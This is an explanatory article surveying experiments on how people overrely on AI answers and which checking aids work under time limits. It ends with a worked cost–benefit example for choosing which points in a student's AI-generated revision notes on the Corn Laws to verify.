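Checking takes less effort if the evidence is close at hand. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US adults to judge 15 AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 70% of the answers were right. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

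| Evidence | Seconds per answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

(The last two columns are estimates that follow from the overall acceptance and accuracy rates. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.)

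Overall accuracy was similar: 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the AI explanation. But someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people caught the errors. The AI explanation saved about 20 seconds per answer and more than doubled how often people accepted wrong answers. Nearly all of these people had looked at the evidence, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence.

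The paragraphs saved 13 seconds per answer, but they don't clearly meet the first condition, because they seem to have made people stricter with both right and wrong answers. Three paragraphs may not contain enough to confirm a right answer, especially one that summarizes a whole article. On lists and summaries, people with the full article judged answers significantly more accurately than people with the AI explanation.

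This was a harsh test of AI help because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. A model told to look for errors might well have done better. But students can easily get similarly one-sided help by asking a chatbot to defend its answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to question it further when they suspected an error, rather than turn to outside sources. One said they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me".

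### Links, contradictions and expressions of doubt

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help people judge a chatbot's answers. They gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta got half of them wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three links or both.

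| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Without explanations or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.)

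Links meet the first condition, but explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points. People also took about 13 seconds longer when the answer was right and about 23 seconds longer when it was wrong.

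The effect was probably small because 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. On questions where people did click, they spent about 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, people got 37% of the questions right if they clicked a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Those who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

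People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This happened in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and concerned different questions, so this comparison is weaker than the one for links.

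A chatbot can also express doubt about its answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Numerical confidence ratings may work less well. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain. These participants did not perform significantly better than those who saw only the AI's explanation. Short expressions of doubt take almost no time to read, so they could suit hurried people, but the 2021 study did not test its confidence display under a deadline.

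### Answering first or waiting

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision to make people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists have a similar purpose. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

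People in these three conditions followed 48% of the AI's wrong identifications, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. The three methods didn't differ significantly. But even with forcing, people found the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, while people without the AI found it in 49%.

Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, it must have made them a little less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases, so forcing doesn't fully meet the first condition.

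The answer-first method still reduced overreliance under a deadline in the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. Hurried people followed 44% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations when they answered before seeing the advice, compared with 59% when the advice came with the puzzle. But answering first took them 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, so they finished about a quarter fewer puzzles, and their average scores were about the same with either method.

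The method may work less well for writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used an AI to write customer-support answers based on a document. The researchers tested three extra steps: reading the document first, highlighting the relevant text, or writing an answer before seeing the AI's. These steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from the AI's false statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting text to it. A student who did this could have notes that give both 1846 and 1848 as the year the Corn Laws were repealed.

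The evidence for asking people questions before they accept an AI draft is also weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some first identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who identified assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the group without questions to judge the drafts correctly. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, even though people missed fewer errors with the questions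 about assumptions.

Waiting for an AI's answer helps only if people have something to think about in the meantime. When Tan and colleagues delayed a chatbot's replies, 140 participants noticed, but only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions. A 30-second wait is long enough to form an opinion about a photograph of a meal, but it doesn't help a student who has no idea when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws.

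### Warnings and training

The simplest measure is a general warning. Every student in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw the note "AI generated content can include mistakes", and those who gave no reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. The experiment had no group without the note, so the note may have helped a little. But a warning on every answer doesn't show students which answers to check, and they may soon stop reading it.

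A warning can also be about the user's own behaviour. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an interface that shows writers how much of their text resembles the AI's. The interface seemed to make writers more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it. Noticing that a sentence came from a chatbot could prompt them to check it, though it doesn't show that the sentence is wrong.

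Training is attractive for people under pressure because it happens before the deadline, but it is hard to say how well it works. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that trained employees reported both more critical engagement and more complacent use. Tao and colleagues describe a writing course by Alshehri and colleagues that taught students to work with AI and had them log their reasons for accepting or rejecting its output. The students' writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking higher, but the researchers didn't measure whether they accepted fewer bad suggestions.

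Knowing the subject may matter as much as knowing about AI. Some students recognized the made-up theory because it contradicted what they already knew about learning. Tao and colleagues worry that asking for reasons will therefore mainly help students who are already well prepared.

### What fits within a time limit

Of the experiments described here, only the one by Swaroop and colleagues tested a measure on both hurried and unhurried people. The experiments on written reasons, supporting evidence, source links and question prompts didn't vary the time available, so how long people took in them gives only a rough idea of which measures would fit within a time limit.

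| Experiment | What people did | Seconds per item | Items in ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tao and colleagues | Accepted or rejected | 15 | about 40 |
| | Also wrote a reason | 37 | about 16 |
| Irons and colleagues | Used an AI explanation | 25 | about 24 |
| | Used three paragraphs | 33 | about 18 |
| | Used the full article | 46 | about 13 |
| Kim and colleagues | Had links but didn't click | 65 | about 9 |
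| | Clicked a link | 127 | about 5 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, hurried | Saw advice with the puzzle | 41 | about 15 |
| | Answered first | 55 | about 11 |

(The figures for written reasons are medians for students who didn't accept everything. The tasks differ, so the times are comparable only within each experiment.)

With 30 seconds per item, the typical person would have time to accept or reject a suggestion without giving a reason, or to read an AI explanation. People accepted more wrong answers in these conditions than in the others tested in the same experiments. A forced 30-second wait would use up all of that time.

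In ten minutes, people could give reasons for all eight suggestions, which took about five minutes, but could answer only four or five questions if they had to open a source for each. They would probably work faster under a time limit, but these requirements might then lose their effect. Students who gave reasons but accepted all eight suggestions spent only about 15 seconds on each, and people may do the same when they have to give reasons in a hurry.

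### Choosing what to check

People who use a chatbot to save time can reasonably object that checking everything uses up most of the time saved. If a chatbot takes a minute to write a student revision notes with ten points, and each point takes three minutes to check, she spends about half an hour on notes she could perhaps have written herself in 40 minutes. She would save more time by checking only the points where an error is fairly likely and would do serious harm.

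Suppose she has ten minutes, enough for three checks, and each check would catch an error 80% of the time. Under the cost–benefit rule, the value of each check is the chance of an error × 0.8 × the loss. These numbers are invented.

| Point in her notes | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Value of a check (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation from Peel for her essay | 30% | 40 | 9.6 |
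| A named historian's argument | 25% | 40 | 8.0 |
| Date of the repeal | 10% | 60 | 4.8 |
| Grain price set by the 1815 law | 15% | 30 | 3.6 |
| Year a campaign group began | 20% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Vote count in Parliament | 30% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Year the Irish famine began | 3% | 40 | 0.96 |
| Birthplace of a minor politician | 40% | 2 | 0.64 |
| Peel was prime minister | 1% | 60 | 0.48 |
| Names of the campaign's leaders | 2% | 30 | 0.48 |

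She should check the quotation, the historian's argument and the date of the repeal. These three checks take nine minutes and are worth 22.4 minutes, about 71% of the value of checking all ten points. Checking three points at random would be worth only 9.4 minutes on average, barely more than it takes. Checking the three points most likely to be wrong would be worth 11.4 minutes, because two of them hardly matter. Checking all ten would take 30 minutes and be worth 31.4, so it would hardly be worthwhile even if she had the time.

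With these numbers, checking would reduce the average number of errors in her notes from 1.8 to 1.2, and most of the remaining errors would be in points that matter little. She also needs time to choose what to check. Three checks leave her one minute for this, or six seconds per point.

Some evidence suggests that targeting works under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. Among hurried people in the group that overrelied more, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles, it took longer without making them more accurate. The group that overrelied less gained little from it on hard puzzles. The researchers did this analysis after the experiment and on small groups, so the finding needs a direct test. In the image experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus aimed at images on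 which the AI was unsure also worked better than one for all images.

Targeting works only if the student can roughly estimate the chance of each error. If she puts the chance of a wrong repeal date at 2%, that check drops from third place to joint sixth, and the wrong date, 1848, stays in her notes. Software could help by flagging contradictions or low-confidence answers, but the student can better judge which errors would hurt her in the exam.
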